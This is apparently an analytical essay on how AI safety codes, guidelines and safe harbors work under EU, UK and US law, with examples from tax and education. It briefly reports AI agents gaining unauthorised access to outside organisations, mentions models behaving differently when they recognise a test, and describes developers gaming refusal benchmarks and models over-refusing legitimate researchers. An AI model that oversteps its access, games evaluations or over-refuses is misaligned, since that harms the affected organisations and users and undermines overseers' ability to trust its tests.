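The developer in the example met the five-day deadline. Under Article 55, it may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission still judges each case. If the developer had learned on the first day that the thief was about to sell the weights, the Commission could conclude that waiting until the fourth day was an undue delay. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty".

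A harmonised standard would protect the developer better. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who meets the standard complies with the duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). If a standard required developers to report stolen weights within five days, the Commission would have to rebut that presumption before it could punish a developer for taking four days.

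The Code gives no such presumption, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By that update, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so the strongest protection in the Act was not yet available to their providers. The Commission instead referred providers to the Code, which it described as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard.

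Specialists disagree about whether complying with the Code gives a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it does, but the research service has the better reading. Article 55 mentions the presumption only in its sentence about harmonised standards, and there would be little point in treating codes as a stopgap "until a harmonised standard is published" if both had the same effect. The confusion is understandable, because the Commission promises signatories "more legal certainty" in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

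Even a presumption of conformity may not protect a developer against every claimant. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had swollen and cracked the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. EU law presumed that stone made to a harmonised standard was fit for use. The Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the ordinary law of sale. Someone injured through the use of stolen model weights could likewise argue that a presumption under the AI Act applies only to that Act, and that a national court should decide for itself whether the developer was careless.

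The Code could once have become much closer to binding law. Article 56 originally let the Commission approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union", according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The meaning of this phrase was unclear, but on one reading every provider would have had to follow an approved code, even without signing it. The EU removed this power in July 2026 when it amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* quotes the reason given in the proposal, that codes "have limited legal effect". The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate.

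### Why guidelines bind the Commission more than the courts

Commission guidelines do not bind companies, and only the courts can give a final interpretation of the Act. Three older cases, none about AI, show what legal force such guidelines still have.

In 1989 the Court of Justice held that two Commission recommendations gave Salvatore Grimaldi no enforceable right, but that national judges had to take them into consideration, particularly where they helped to explain binding law. Grimaldi had relied on them to seek compensation in Belgium for a hand condition that the country did not list as an occupational disease. Courts usually extend the Court's reasoning to other non-binding EU documents, so a judge may reject the Commission's view of the AI Act but should not ignore it.

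The Commission has less freedom than the judge to depart from its guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), members of a heating-pipe cartel challenged fines that the Commission had calculated using its published guidelines. The court held that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines and announces that it will apply them. It may depart from them in a particular case only if it gives reasons that are compatible with equal treatment.

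The companies lost, however. The Commission had published the guidelines after the cartel ended, and the companies argued that they had expected lower fines under its earlier practice. The court answered that a careful company could have foreseen a change in fining policy. A provider can therefore rely on current guidelines much more safely than it can assume the Commission will never make them stricter.

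*Expedia* (2012) shows that this restraint does not extend to other authorities. The Commission had announced that it would not pursue certain agreements between competitors whose combined market share was at most 10%. France's competition authority fined the travel company Expedia and the French national railway over a joint venture, estimating that their share was higher, which Expedia disputed. The Court of Justice held that France could act even if their share was 10% or less, because the announcement limited only the Commission. National authorities could still take it into account.

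A company that adapts someone else's model using 30% of the original computing power falls just under the one-third cutoff in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission would need a good reason to treat this company as the provider of a new model while leaving similar companies alone, but a court could still decide that the Act covers it.

*Expedia* is a smaller problem for this company than for one that makes high-risk systems. Only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so there is no other enforcer that could ignore its guidelines. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, and they do not have to follow the Commission's examples of those systems.

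In the United States, a court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's limit for poisons in corn because the agency had bound itself to the limit without first giving the public notice and a chance to comment. An EU court would be more likely to leave the Commission's guidelines in place and hold the Commission to them. The Commission can therefore more easily give companies a quick answer they can rely on, but the public has less say in it.

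### A guide to one part of the Code

Providers that want to follow the Code also have to interpret it. Commitment 8 requires them to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". On October 28, 2026, the EU Publications Office issued a study of this commitment, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It examines how providers should interpret the commitment and what they should do first.

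The study concentrates on the first requirement, Measure 8.1, as the part most in need of clarification. Providers must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The study interprets the measure as a court would interpret a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the measure's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has a real effect).

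Suppose the head of research at a large developer, who decides which models to train, is also in charge of monitoring their risks. The words "define clear responsibilities" do not obviously forbid this, since one person can clearly hold two jobs, but the surrounding text suggests they should be read to forbid it. Under Measure 8.1's own presumption, a provider fulfils the measure if it arranges the four responsibilities in a specified way, in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. The measure's purpose supports the same reading, because someone who wants to finish a model is badly placed to warn against it. A company with 20 employees could still argue from proportionality that it cannot avoid some overlap.

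The study then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses its analysis to set priorities for each measure, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A compliance officer will probably find the checklist more useful than the legal analysis, but the checklist has even less legal force than Commission guidelines. The Commission has not announced that it will treat providers that complete it as compliant, so the reasoning in *Dansk Rørindustri* would be hard to apply.

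Like Commitment 8, the Code's requirement that providers use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for many new models needs explaining. The AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence this requires and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Code was drafted to explain a vague duty, and it has created narrower vague duties of its own. It is much easier to have a useful disagreement about who should monitor risks than about whether a company has "mitigated systemic risk".

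### Who signed, and what signing has been worth

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", as TechInformed reported. It has to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations. The first list of signatories contained no Chinese company.

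Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is voluntary, so refusing to sign was not in itself a legal risk. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they don't follow the Code.

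The Commission, quoted by Kodama and Chen, expects a provider that rejects the Code to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. It must therefore still work through the Code in detail. Signatories get what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "increased trust", and the Commission may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

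The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

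Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some providers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. She did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether those left out were signatories, as the promised trust would suggest.

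Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, came under EU scrutiny after security incidents. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, Euronext reported. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including the number of incidents, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

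So signing the Code has not stopped the AI Office from investigating, and it should not, given what the Act provides. It may have made the early conversations friendlier. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to go further and fully enforce the Code, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to develop the means to check those declarations.

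Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the Commission could not enforce any containment measures the Code set for test environments, however good they were. A provider's signature would not change this, because the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act.

### Ofcom's codes and the ceiling

British online safety law gives a company more protection for following a code. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to take proportionate measures against illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, drafts codes that recommend measures, consults on them, and submits them to the government, which puts them before Parliament. A service that adopts the measures recommended for a duty is "treated as complying" with that duty. This is a full safe harbor,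 so neither Ofcom nor a court can consider whether the service should have done more.

A service may also choose its own measures, but it must then record them, explain how they satisfy the duty, and pay particular attention to free expression and privacy. Departing from a code doesn't in itself make a service liable, though courts and Ofcom must take the code into account where relevant.

Critics, including the Online Safety Act Network, which campaigns for effective use of the law, argue that this arrangement makes the codes a ceiling on what services must do. Each service must assess the risks it creates, even if it follows the codes. But suppose a video service's assessment finds that strangers are using one of its features to contact children, and no measure in the code covers that feature. The service can follow the code, leave the feature unchanged, and still count as having complied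 with its duty to deal with the danger. Campaigners have asked Ofcom to add a general measure requiring services to address whatever risks their assessments identify.

Ofcom replies partly that Parliament made this choice. The Act requires a code's measures to be clear and detailed enough for services to understand what to do. The measures must also be proportionate and technically feasible, so Ofcom needs evidence for each one. A general instruction to deal with every known risk would come close to repeating the statute. Ofcom also describes its first codes as a foundation, and in June 2025 it proposed further measures on livestreaming and on technology that detects illegal material.

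The reply explains why a code has gaps better than it explains why a service should be immune when a risk falls into one. Parliament could have limited this protection to the risks that a measure was meant to address. Ofcom cannot make that change itself, and adding measures helps only with risks it has already studied. An AI regulator would face the same problem more often, because a developer's tests may reveal a capability that nobody knew about when the regulator wrote its code.

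### A code that shifts the burden of proof

The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses codes in almost the opposite way. Employers must ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts allow an employer to omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces most of the act, can approve codes of practice after consultation and with a minister's consent.

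One such code deals with legionella, bacteria that grow in water systems and can cause fatal pneumonia. Under the code, an employer should appoint a competent person to take responsibility for controlling the bacteria, much as an AI provider should decide who manages its risks under Commitment 8. Failing to appoint someone is not automatically an offence. But if a prosecutor shows that the employer did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the point at issue as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A hotel without a responsible person could escape conviction if its records convinced the court that its automatic system had kept the water safe.

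The statute gives no matching protection to employers that follow a code. The Health and Safety Executive says in its approved codes that people who follow the advice will be doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the advice covers. That assurance is valuable, but it comes from the regulator, not the statute. It is also limited to those matters, so a hotel that fully followed the legionella code could still face prosecution over a fire exit, or over a danger in its water system that the code didn't mention.

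Making a defendant prove something in a criminal case is in tension with the presumption of innocence. In 2002 the Court of Appeal upheld a related provision that requires employers to prove that they could not reasonably have done more. The court did so partly because employers choose to run a regulated business and know far more than a prosecutor about what they could have done. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a company that builds frontier models.

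### Which effect would suit a duty on catastrophic risk?

| Document | If a company follows it | If a company does something else | Whom it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | It can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission still judges the case | It must demonstrate another adequate way to comply | Nobody strictly; signatories in practice |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission needs good reasons to take a different view | No automatic consequence | Mainly the Commission; courts consider them |
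| EU harmonised standard | The law presumes that it complies | It must demonstrate compliance by other means | Whoever has to rebut the presumption |
| Ofcom code | The law treats it as complying | It must record and justify its own measures | Ofcom and the courts |
| Approved workplace code | Strong evidence that it did enough on the matters covered | Once a prosecutor proves the departure, it must prove that it complied in another way | Employers that depart from the code |

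These effects matter most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the developer whose weights were stolen had limited outgoing data with its own method instead of the one in a code, and experts are evenly divided on whether its method was as good. The developer would win under an ordinary duty of care, because its accuser has to prove the case, but lose under the workplace model, where the burden of proof is on the employer. Article 55 requires the developer to demonstrate that its method was adequate, which seems to put it in a similar position to the employer, although the Commission would probably still have to prove an infringement before imposing a fine.

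Now suppose the developer followed the code exactly, but its own tests had shown that the model could trick employees into copying the weights, a danger the code did not cover. Under a provision like the Online Safety Act's, the developer has complied with its duty despite the test results. The Commission could use the results to rebut a presumption of conformity. Under the workplace model, a prosecutor could argue that the developer knew about the danger and could reasonably have dealt with it.

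For catastrophic risk, the second case is a strong argument against Ofcom's model. The developer usually learns of a new danger before the regulator does, and that is when it matters most that the developer acts. Under the workplace model, the duty still applies in that situation. The developer, which has the most information, must also explain why it rejected a precaution that the regulator thought necessary.

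Putting the burden of proof on developers has a serious drawback, though. Evidence about how well an alternative to the code prevents catastrophes will often be weak, so developers will often lose. They would then treat the code as nearly binding, even where they had a better idea. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting developers submit alternatives for approval before using them. It would also be wise to limit the shift in the burden to precautions that engineers understand fairly well, such as guarding model weights and isolating test servers.

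Some parts of a duty, such as the deadline for reporting stolen model weights, could still have a full safe harbor. If the law treated every report within five days as on time, the worst result would be a report that arrived on the fifth day when it should have arrived on the second. A legislature could accept that delay in exchange for a deadline nobody has to litigate, and could require faster warnings when lives are in immediate danger, as California already does.

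## Whether firms game safe harbors and who else is harmed

Safe harbors encourage developers to do only the minimum. If one covers every report of stolen model weights made within five days, some developers will wait until the fifth. Badly drafted safe harbors also allow gaming, which is worse because it defeats the purpose of the requirement. Safe harbors can also hurt people who have no say in whether anyone uses them.

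### Why conduct gathers at the edge

In the 2016 article "Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks", Morse argued that a safe harbor draws conduct to its edge from both sides, an effect known as convergence. Morse gave the University of Texas School of Law an example. Suppose the law forbids improper gifts to officials, and the government announces that it won't question a lobbyist who spends up to $10 on an official's food and drink. Lobbyists will then tend to spend exactly $10.

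For example, suppose the fine for an improper gift is $5,000. Under the open standard, a cautious lobbyist thinks a $6 sandwich carries a 1.3% chance of a fine and a $10 lunch a 1.5% chance. Choosing the lunch adds $10 to the expected fine, but the extra goodwill is worth only $5, so the lobbyist buys the sandwich. With the safe harbor, neither meal carries any risk, so the lobbyist buys the lunch.

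A second lobbyist has been spending $25 on lunch, which carries a 2% chance of a fine, or $100 in expected fines. Before the safe harbor, a $10 lunch carried $75 in expected fines, so spending $25 added only $25 in expected fines and brought $40 more in goodwill. Because the safe harbor covers only the $10 lunch, spending $25 now adds the full $100 in expected fines, and the lobbyist switches to the $10 lunch.

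A third lobbyist buys $80 dinners, each worth $1,000 more in goodwill than a lunch. Each dinner carries a 5% chance of a fine, which costs $250 on average, so this lobbyist ignores the safe harbor. A sure shipwreck that treats every meal above $50 as improper would work better here. It might raise the chance of a fine for the $80 dinner to 30%, which costs $1,500 on average. A $50 dinner is worth $700 more than a lunch and carries $200 in expected fines, so the lobbyist would switch to that. The other two lobbyists wouldn't change what they do, because the standard would still govern their meals.

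| Lobbyist | Open standard | With a $10 safe harbor | With a sure shipwreck above $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $6 | $10 | $6 |
| Ordinary | $25 | $10 | $25 |
| Bold | $80 | $80 | $50 |

A sure shipwreck, a rule that specifies conduct that definitely breaks the law, leads firms that would have crossed its line to stop just short of it. It does not draw firms already on the permitted side closer to the line. For a regulator worried mainly about the worst conduct, it is more useful than a safe harbor, because the boldest firms can ignore a safe harbor.

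Convergence can also reduce precautions overall. Suppose three AI developers spend $10 million, $30 million and $60 million on protecting model weights, and a regulator offers a safe harbor that costs $35 million to meet. The second developer raises its spending to $35 million. The third cuts its spending to $35 million, if it was spending the other $25 million mainly for fear of lawsuits. The first doesn't seek the safe harbor and still spends $10 million. Total spending falls from $100 million to $80 million, even though the safe harbor requires more than the developers' original average of about $33 million.

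None of these firms has gamed a safe harbor. A lobbyist would probably be gaming one by buying the same official a $10 lunch on all 250 working days of the year, because each lunch is within the safe harbor but together they are worth $2,500.

### The inversion test

The US Treasury faced both problems when it tried to define "substantial business activities" for companies that move their legal home abroad. In such a move, called a corporate inversion, a US company places itself under a new foreign parent and operates much as before. Around 2000, many of the new parents were in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which have no corporate income tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (2019).

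Congress responded in 2004. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent, the United States still taxes it as an American company. If they own between 60% and 80%, the company loses some tax benefits. A group with substantial business activities in the new country avoids both consequences, but Congress didn't say how much activity counts as substantial.

The IRS's *Guidance Under Section 7874 Regarding Expatriated Entities and Their Foreign Parents* (2006) gave companies two ways to pass. Under the safe harbor, a group needed at least 10% each of its employees (by headcount and by pay), tangible business assets and sales in the new country. Other groups could still pass a general test that weighed all the facts. The Treasury and the IRS said they wanted to offer certainty without ruling out companies that had a real presence but missed the 10% mark. They had considered a higher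 figure, but public comments persuaded them that 10% was reasonable. They left out patents and other intangible assets because their value and location are hard to determine. This probably also made the safe harbor harder to game, since a company can move a patent by signing a document.

Five examples illustrated the general test.

| Example from 2006 | Employees in the new country | Assets there | Sales there | Substantial? |
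|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre and office support | Under 2% | About 2% | Under 3% | No |
| Long-established factory | Under 5% | About 4% | Under 2% | No |
| Financial group that recently bought property there | Under 5% | Over 10% | Under 3% | No |
| Local company that merged with a larger US competitor | About 11% | About 10% | About 7% | Yes |
| Technology company that closed its US operations | Nearly all | Nearly all | Not given | Yes |

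The financial group had bought the property within the previous two years, left an outside agent to manage it, and had no strategic reason to own it. The example showed that companies couldn't establish a substantial presence simply by buying property. The merged company passed even though its sales fell short of the safe harbor, so advisers could see that 10% wasn't the legal minimum.

In 2009 the Treasury removed the safe harbor and the examples. It explained in the Federal Register (2009) that the safe harbor might cover transactions at odds with the purpose of the law, which was to stop companies from avoiding tax merely by changing where they were organised. It gave no reason for removing the examples, and said the IRS would still not ordinarily rule on the question for individual companies.

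The Tax Adviser's *Sec. 7874* (2010), written for tax practitioners, says the Treasury "presumably" removed the safe harbor because it could apply to the wrong transactions, which is the reason the Treasury gave. The article objects that the removal made it harder for advisers to conclude that a plan was more likely than not to succeed. It favored a revised safe harbor, or further anti-abuse provisions with examples of companies that do not qualify.

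The Treasury didn't identify the transactions that worried it. Companies may have been gaming the safe harbor by shifting staff and property to reach 10%. But a group with three-quarters of its business in the United States and 10% in Britain could also have moved its legal home to Britain without relocating anyone. That group would have used the safe harbor as written, and the problem would be the threshold the Treasury chose. The Treasury's stated reason fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

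The same document did describe firms gaming another part of the law, which applied only if a foreign company acquired "substantially all" of an American company's property. Some deals used two foreign buyers so that each could argue it had acquired only part. The Treasury responded by treating buyers that act under one plan as if each had made the whole acquisition.

For the next three years companies had only the vague standard, and several inverted anyway. The Congressional Research Service names the insurance firm Aon and the drilling companies Ensco and Rowan, which all moved to Britain under the exemption for substantial activities. The restaurant chain Tim Hortons used the same exemption in 2009 to return to Canada, where it had started. The drillers' work in the North Sea may have given them an advantage, but these moves are evidence against the belief that companies avoid conduct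 that a vague standard might prohibit. Raskolnikov also doubts this belief in writing about legal advice.

The Treasury then set a fixed threshold. From June 2012, a group had substantial activities "only if" at least 25% of its employees, their pay, its assets and its income were in the new country. One commenter had asked for a new safe harbor with a higher percentage, but the Treasury said in the Federal Register (2012) that it chose a binding rule because it would offer more certainty and be easier to administer. The Congressional Research Service instead says the Treasury was responding to growing use of the exemption, which is plausible but is not the reason the Treasury gave. The Service also describes the change as raising the safe harbor from 10% to 25%. This understates the change, because a company with 9% could still have passed in 2006, while one with 24% failed automatically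 after 2012.

Some companies objected that a global business might not have 25% of its activity in any one country. Others asked the Treasury to restore the general test with a safe harbor, or to let companies below 25% rebut a presumption against them. The IRS's *Substantial Business Activities* (2015) rejected all these requests and made the rule final. It also kept a clause that disregards employees, assets or income that a company places in the new country as part of a plan with "a principal purpose" of avoiding the law.

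Suppose a group has 1,000 employees, of whom 230 work in Ireland. Before moving its legal home there, it transfers another 40 from Ohio, bringing the Irish total to 270, or 27%, which would pass the headcount test. If it moved the 40 mainly to pass, the clause excludes them from the Irish figure but not from the worldwide total, so the group has 230 out of 1,000, or 23%, and fails. One commenter wanted the Treasury to drop this part of the clause, arguing that a company's purpose is subjective and that considering it would undermine the certainty of a numerical rule. The Treasury answered that without this part, companies could relocate staff or shift income in ways the rest of the rule didn't reach.

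The 25% rule mostly stopped companies from using this method, so they tried to stay under the ownership thresholds instead. If a US company worth $85 billion merges with a foreign one worth $15 billion, its shareholders own 85% of the merged company. If it first pays them a dividend of $30 billion, they own $55 billion out of $70 billion, or 79%, just under the 80% threshold. In 2014 the Treasury announced that it would disregard such unusually large dividends.

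In 2015 the drug company Pfizer planned a merger with the Irish company Allergan that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56% of the combined company, below the 60% line. Allergan had grown large partly by acquiring American companies. In April 2016 the Treasury stopped counting growth from such acquisitions in the previous three years. One advocacy group calculated that this would have raised the Pfizer shareholders' stake to about 70% for the purposes of the rule. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days later.

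So companies worked around binding numerical rules at least as energetically as they had used the safe harbor. The Treasury responded by amending the rules repeatedly over a decade, which it could do because Congress had given it broad power to write regulations against avoidance. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Treasury's regulations were an important factor in the later decline of merger-related inversions. New York's AI office may be able to respond similarly within the limits of its statute, but California's attorney general could not.

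### Starting a wind farm before the deadline

The Treasury removed most of another tax safe harbor in 2025. In July, Congress ended federal tax credits for wind and solar plants that begin operating after 2027, except those whose construction begins by July 4, 2026 (IRS, 2025). Under the long-standing safe harbor, construction counted as begun once a developer had spent 5% of the plant's total cost (Cleary Gottlieb, *Treasury Issues Stricter Beginning of Construction Rules for Wind and Solar Projects*, 2025).

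The owner of a $200 million wind farm could have spent 5% of that, or $10 million, on equipment, stored it in a warehouse and kept its claim to the credit before any work began at the site. Three days after the law passed, an executive order required the Treasury to prevent "the artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility" and to restrict broad safe harbors unless a substantial part of the plant had been built, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Beginning of Construction for Solar and Wind Facilities*. In August the Treasury ended the 5% safe harbor for all wind farms and for solar plants above 1.5 megawatts, so their owners now have to show physical work. The Treasury did this to stop taxpayers from getting around the deadline, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Clean Energy Credit Sunset*.

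Whether early spending counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the deadline. If Congress wanted to give projects already under way a fair chance to finish, an owner who had bought $10 million of equipment could reasonably claim to have such a project. The same purchase looks like a trick if Congress wanted to end the credits as quickly as possible. People can disagree about which purpose applies even though the safe harbor set a precise number.

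The change did not apply to projects whose construction had begun before September 2, 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Highlights of the new sections 45Y and 48E wind and solar beginning*. This protected companies that had already relied on the safe harbor and gave the rest 18 days' notice. An AI regulator that withdraws a safe harbor would also have to decide how much notice to give. A long notice period lets developers rush to qualify, but abrupt withdrawal makes them less willing to rely on the next safe harbor.

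### People outside the safe harbor

People who treat everything outside a safe harbor as illegal can harm those who fall outside it. Morse calls this collateral harm. It is especially likely when an intermediary, such as an employer or a school, applies the safe harbor to other people. Morse identifies three reasons why intermediaries do this, and each has an example outside AI.

In 2004, Texas promised not to flag school districts with up to 8.5% of their pupils in special education. Districts could still serve more, but administrators feared audits and bad publicity, and over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. In a district of 10,000 pupils that matched the state average, that drop would mean 310 fewer children in special education. Other causes may have contributed, but the share settled almost exactly at the benchmark. The state education agency withdrew the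 policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

An employer that uses E-Verify, the federal work-eligibility database, saves on staff training by rejecting everyone the database misses, including people who could prove their eligibility with other documents.

In college sports, stronger groups protected themselves at the expense of weaker ones. In the 1990s the federal Department of Education announced that it would treat a sports program as nondiscriminatory if the ratio of women to men among athletes was close to that among students. A college with equal numbers of male and female students, but 300 male athletes and 200 female ones, could add 100 places for women or cut 100 places for men, and cutting is cheaper. Some colleges did cut men's teams, usually in sports such as wrestling and gymnastics that brought in little money and had few powerful supporters. According to Morse, none cut football.

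An AI safe harbor could harm outsiders in all three ways. Suppose a regulator protects developers whose models refuse nearly all dangerous questions about viruses. A nervous developer might block the whole subject, including questions from vaccine researchers. A hospital might buy only models that qualify for the safe harbor, because checking others takes time, and so reject a university's model that is equally safe but uses a different method. A developer that has to restrict some users' access will probably restrict students on free accounts before its largest corporate customers.

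Morse thinks injured people can sometimes sue the intermediary, and that a court should strike down a safe harbor if the government intends or controls an illegal result. Those lawsuits work best when the intermediary has broken another law. For example, a Texas school district could be sued for illegally refusing a child special education. But a vaccine researcher usually has no legal right to an answer from a chatbot, so an AI regulator would have to prevent most of the harm from such refusals when it designs the safe harbor.

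A safe harbor can discourage over-blocking by counting it as failure. For example, it could require a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous questions and answer at least 95% of legitimate ones on the same subjects. The regulator could also publish an example of a developer that falls outside the safe harbor but still complies, as the Treasury did in 2006 with the merged company. It should also monitor the effects. The share of Texas pupils in special education fell for years, and the agency could have seen this in its own enrolment figures long before 2017.

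### How developers could game an AI safe harbor

A test with a pass mark is the easiest safe harbor to check and among the easiest to game. China's standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, uses question banks and pass rates. How easily developers can game any such test depends on who writes the questions and whether developers see them beforehand.

Suppose a safe harbor protects any developer whose model refuses at least 95% of 500 published requests for help with weapons. Developer H trains its model on those requests until it refuses 99% of them. If someone rewords the requests, the model refuses only 70%. H qualifies for the safe harbor, but its score no longer measures how the model responds to real users. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Even without gaming, a model could pass while answering 25 of the requests, possibly including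 the most dangerous ones.

Developers could also split a large change into small ones, as the companies with two foreign buyers did. If New York required no new report for updates using less than 1% of the original computing power, a developer could split a 9% retraining into ten updates of 0.9% each and never report. The regulator can prevent this by adding up all updates since the last report. The second update would then bring the total to 1.8%, and the developer would have to file.

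Timing offers other opportunities. Because the state acts apply their $500 million revenue threshold to the previous calendar year, a frontier developer that earned $450 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes large only on January 1, 2028. If it releases a powerful model in December 2027, it needs no safety framework for it. The company may simply have finished the model in December, and the law would not ask. Similarly, if a new law exempted models already in training on a certain date, developers would have reason to start a small training run just before it and complete the real work afterwards, much like the owner of the wind farm with equipment in a warehouse. (A threshold can also fail without any gaming, if the technology moves past it.)

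### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping the questions secret works well against training to the test. Suppose the regulator publishes the subjects and the 95% pass mark, then draws 200 requests that the developer has never seen. A model passes if it refuses at least 190. H's model would refuse about 140, so it has practically no chance of passing.

The secrecy also encourages developers who want to be reasonably sure of protection to aim above the official 95% threshold, whereas a fully published test encourages them to stop there. A model that refuses exactly 95% of such requests in general would pass only about 58% of the time, because some draws of test requests are harder than others. A model that refuses 97% would pass about 96% of the time.

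But the test questions may stay secret only until they are first used. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record every request the testers make, so the regulator needs new questions for each test and people who can write them. Developers also need to know in advance which subjects the test will cover. If the regulator kept the subjects secret, the safe harbor would lose the certainty that makes developers willing to meet its conditions.

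A purpose clause like the Treasury's can cover tricks that nobody predicted. It would be hard to apply to H, though, because training a model on dangerous requests is a normal way to make it safer as well as a way to cheat. H's engineers could honestly testify that they wanted the model to refuse weapons requests. The clause would be better if it depended on something measurable. For instance, it could withdraw protection if a model does more than five percentage points worse on reworded requests than on published ones, and H would then lose protection because its gap is 29 points.

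A clause based on purpose also makes honest developers less sure that the safe harbor will protect them. In the earlier calculation, a developer stopped using a $35 million safe harbor once the safe harbor's chance of failing exceeded about a third. A vague purpose clause probably wouldn't create that much doubt by itself, but it could if there were already a risk that a court might strike down the safe harbor.

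Negative examples cost less certainty. The examples of 2006 explained only the Treasury's general test, so the safe harbor itself never had an example of a company that met the percentages and still failed. An AI regulator could attach one to the rule on small updates:

> J plans to retrain its model using 9% of the original computing power. It divides the work into ten updates of 0.9% and releases one a week. The ten updates count as a single modification because together they make J's published report as inaccurate as one large update would.

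Without the reason at the end, another developer could argue that the example covers only updates planned together, and that its own ten updates were separate decisions. Even with a good reason, an example mainly stops tricks that officials have already noticed, and a determined developer may learn from it which facts to change.

The most useful remedy for severe risks is to end a safe harbor's protection once a developer has learned of a serious danger that the conditions don't address and has had a short time to respond. This could keep an AI safe harbor from becoming a ceiling on what developers do, as critics say Ofcom's codes have. Suppose a researcher shows a developer on March 1 that its model will explain how to make a weapon if the user asks in verse. The developer could have 14 days to fix the problem, limit access or explain why neither is necessary. If it did nothing and someone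 used the same method to cause harm on April 1, it would have to defend its conduct under the ordinary standard.

This remedy needs no proof of bad motives, since the date of the researcher's message shows when the developer learned of the problem. It also reduces the damage from convergence, because a developer can't do only what the safe harbor requires once it knows that those requirements are inadequate. But a developer can keep its protection by learning less, for example by canceling an optional test or making it difficult for outsiders to report problems. The safe harbor should therefore also require a minimum amount of testing and a working address for reports, and treat the developer as knowing whatever those would have revealed. A court would have to decide what a skipped test would have found, but the developer could avoid that dispute by running the test.

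## Whether these tools can keep pace with AI

A safe harbor can fail even if every developer meets its conditions honestly, because models may have changed since the regulator wrote it. Worked examples and binding rules can fail for the same reason. A regulator therefore needs to replace these documents before they become outdated, but if it can replace them very quickly, developers have less reason to rely on them.

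### How fast models and regulators move

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows about threefold in the six months after a document is published and about a hundredfold in two years.

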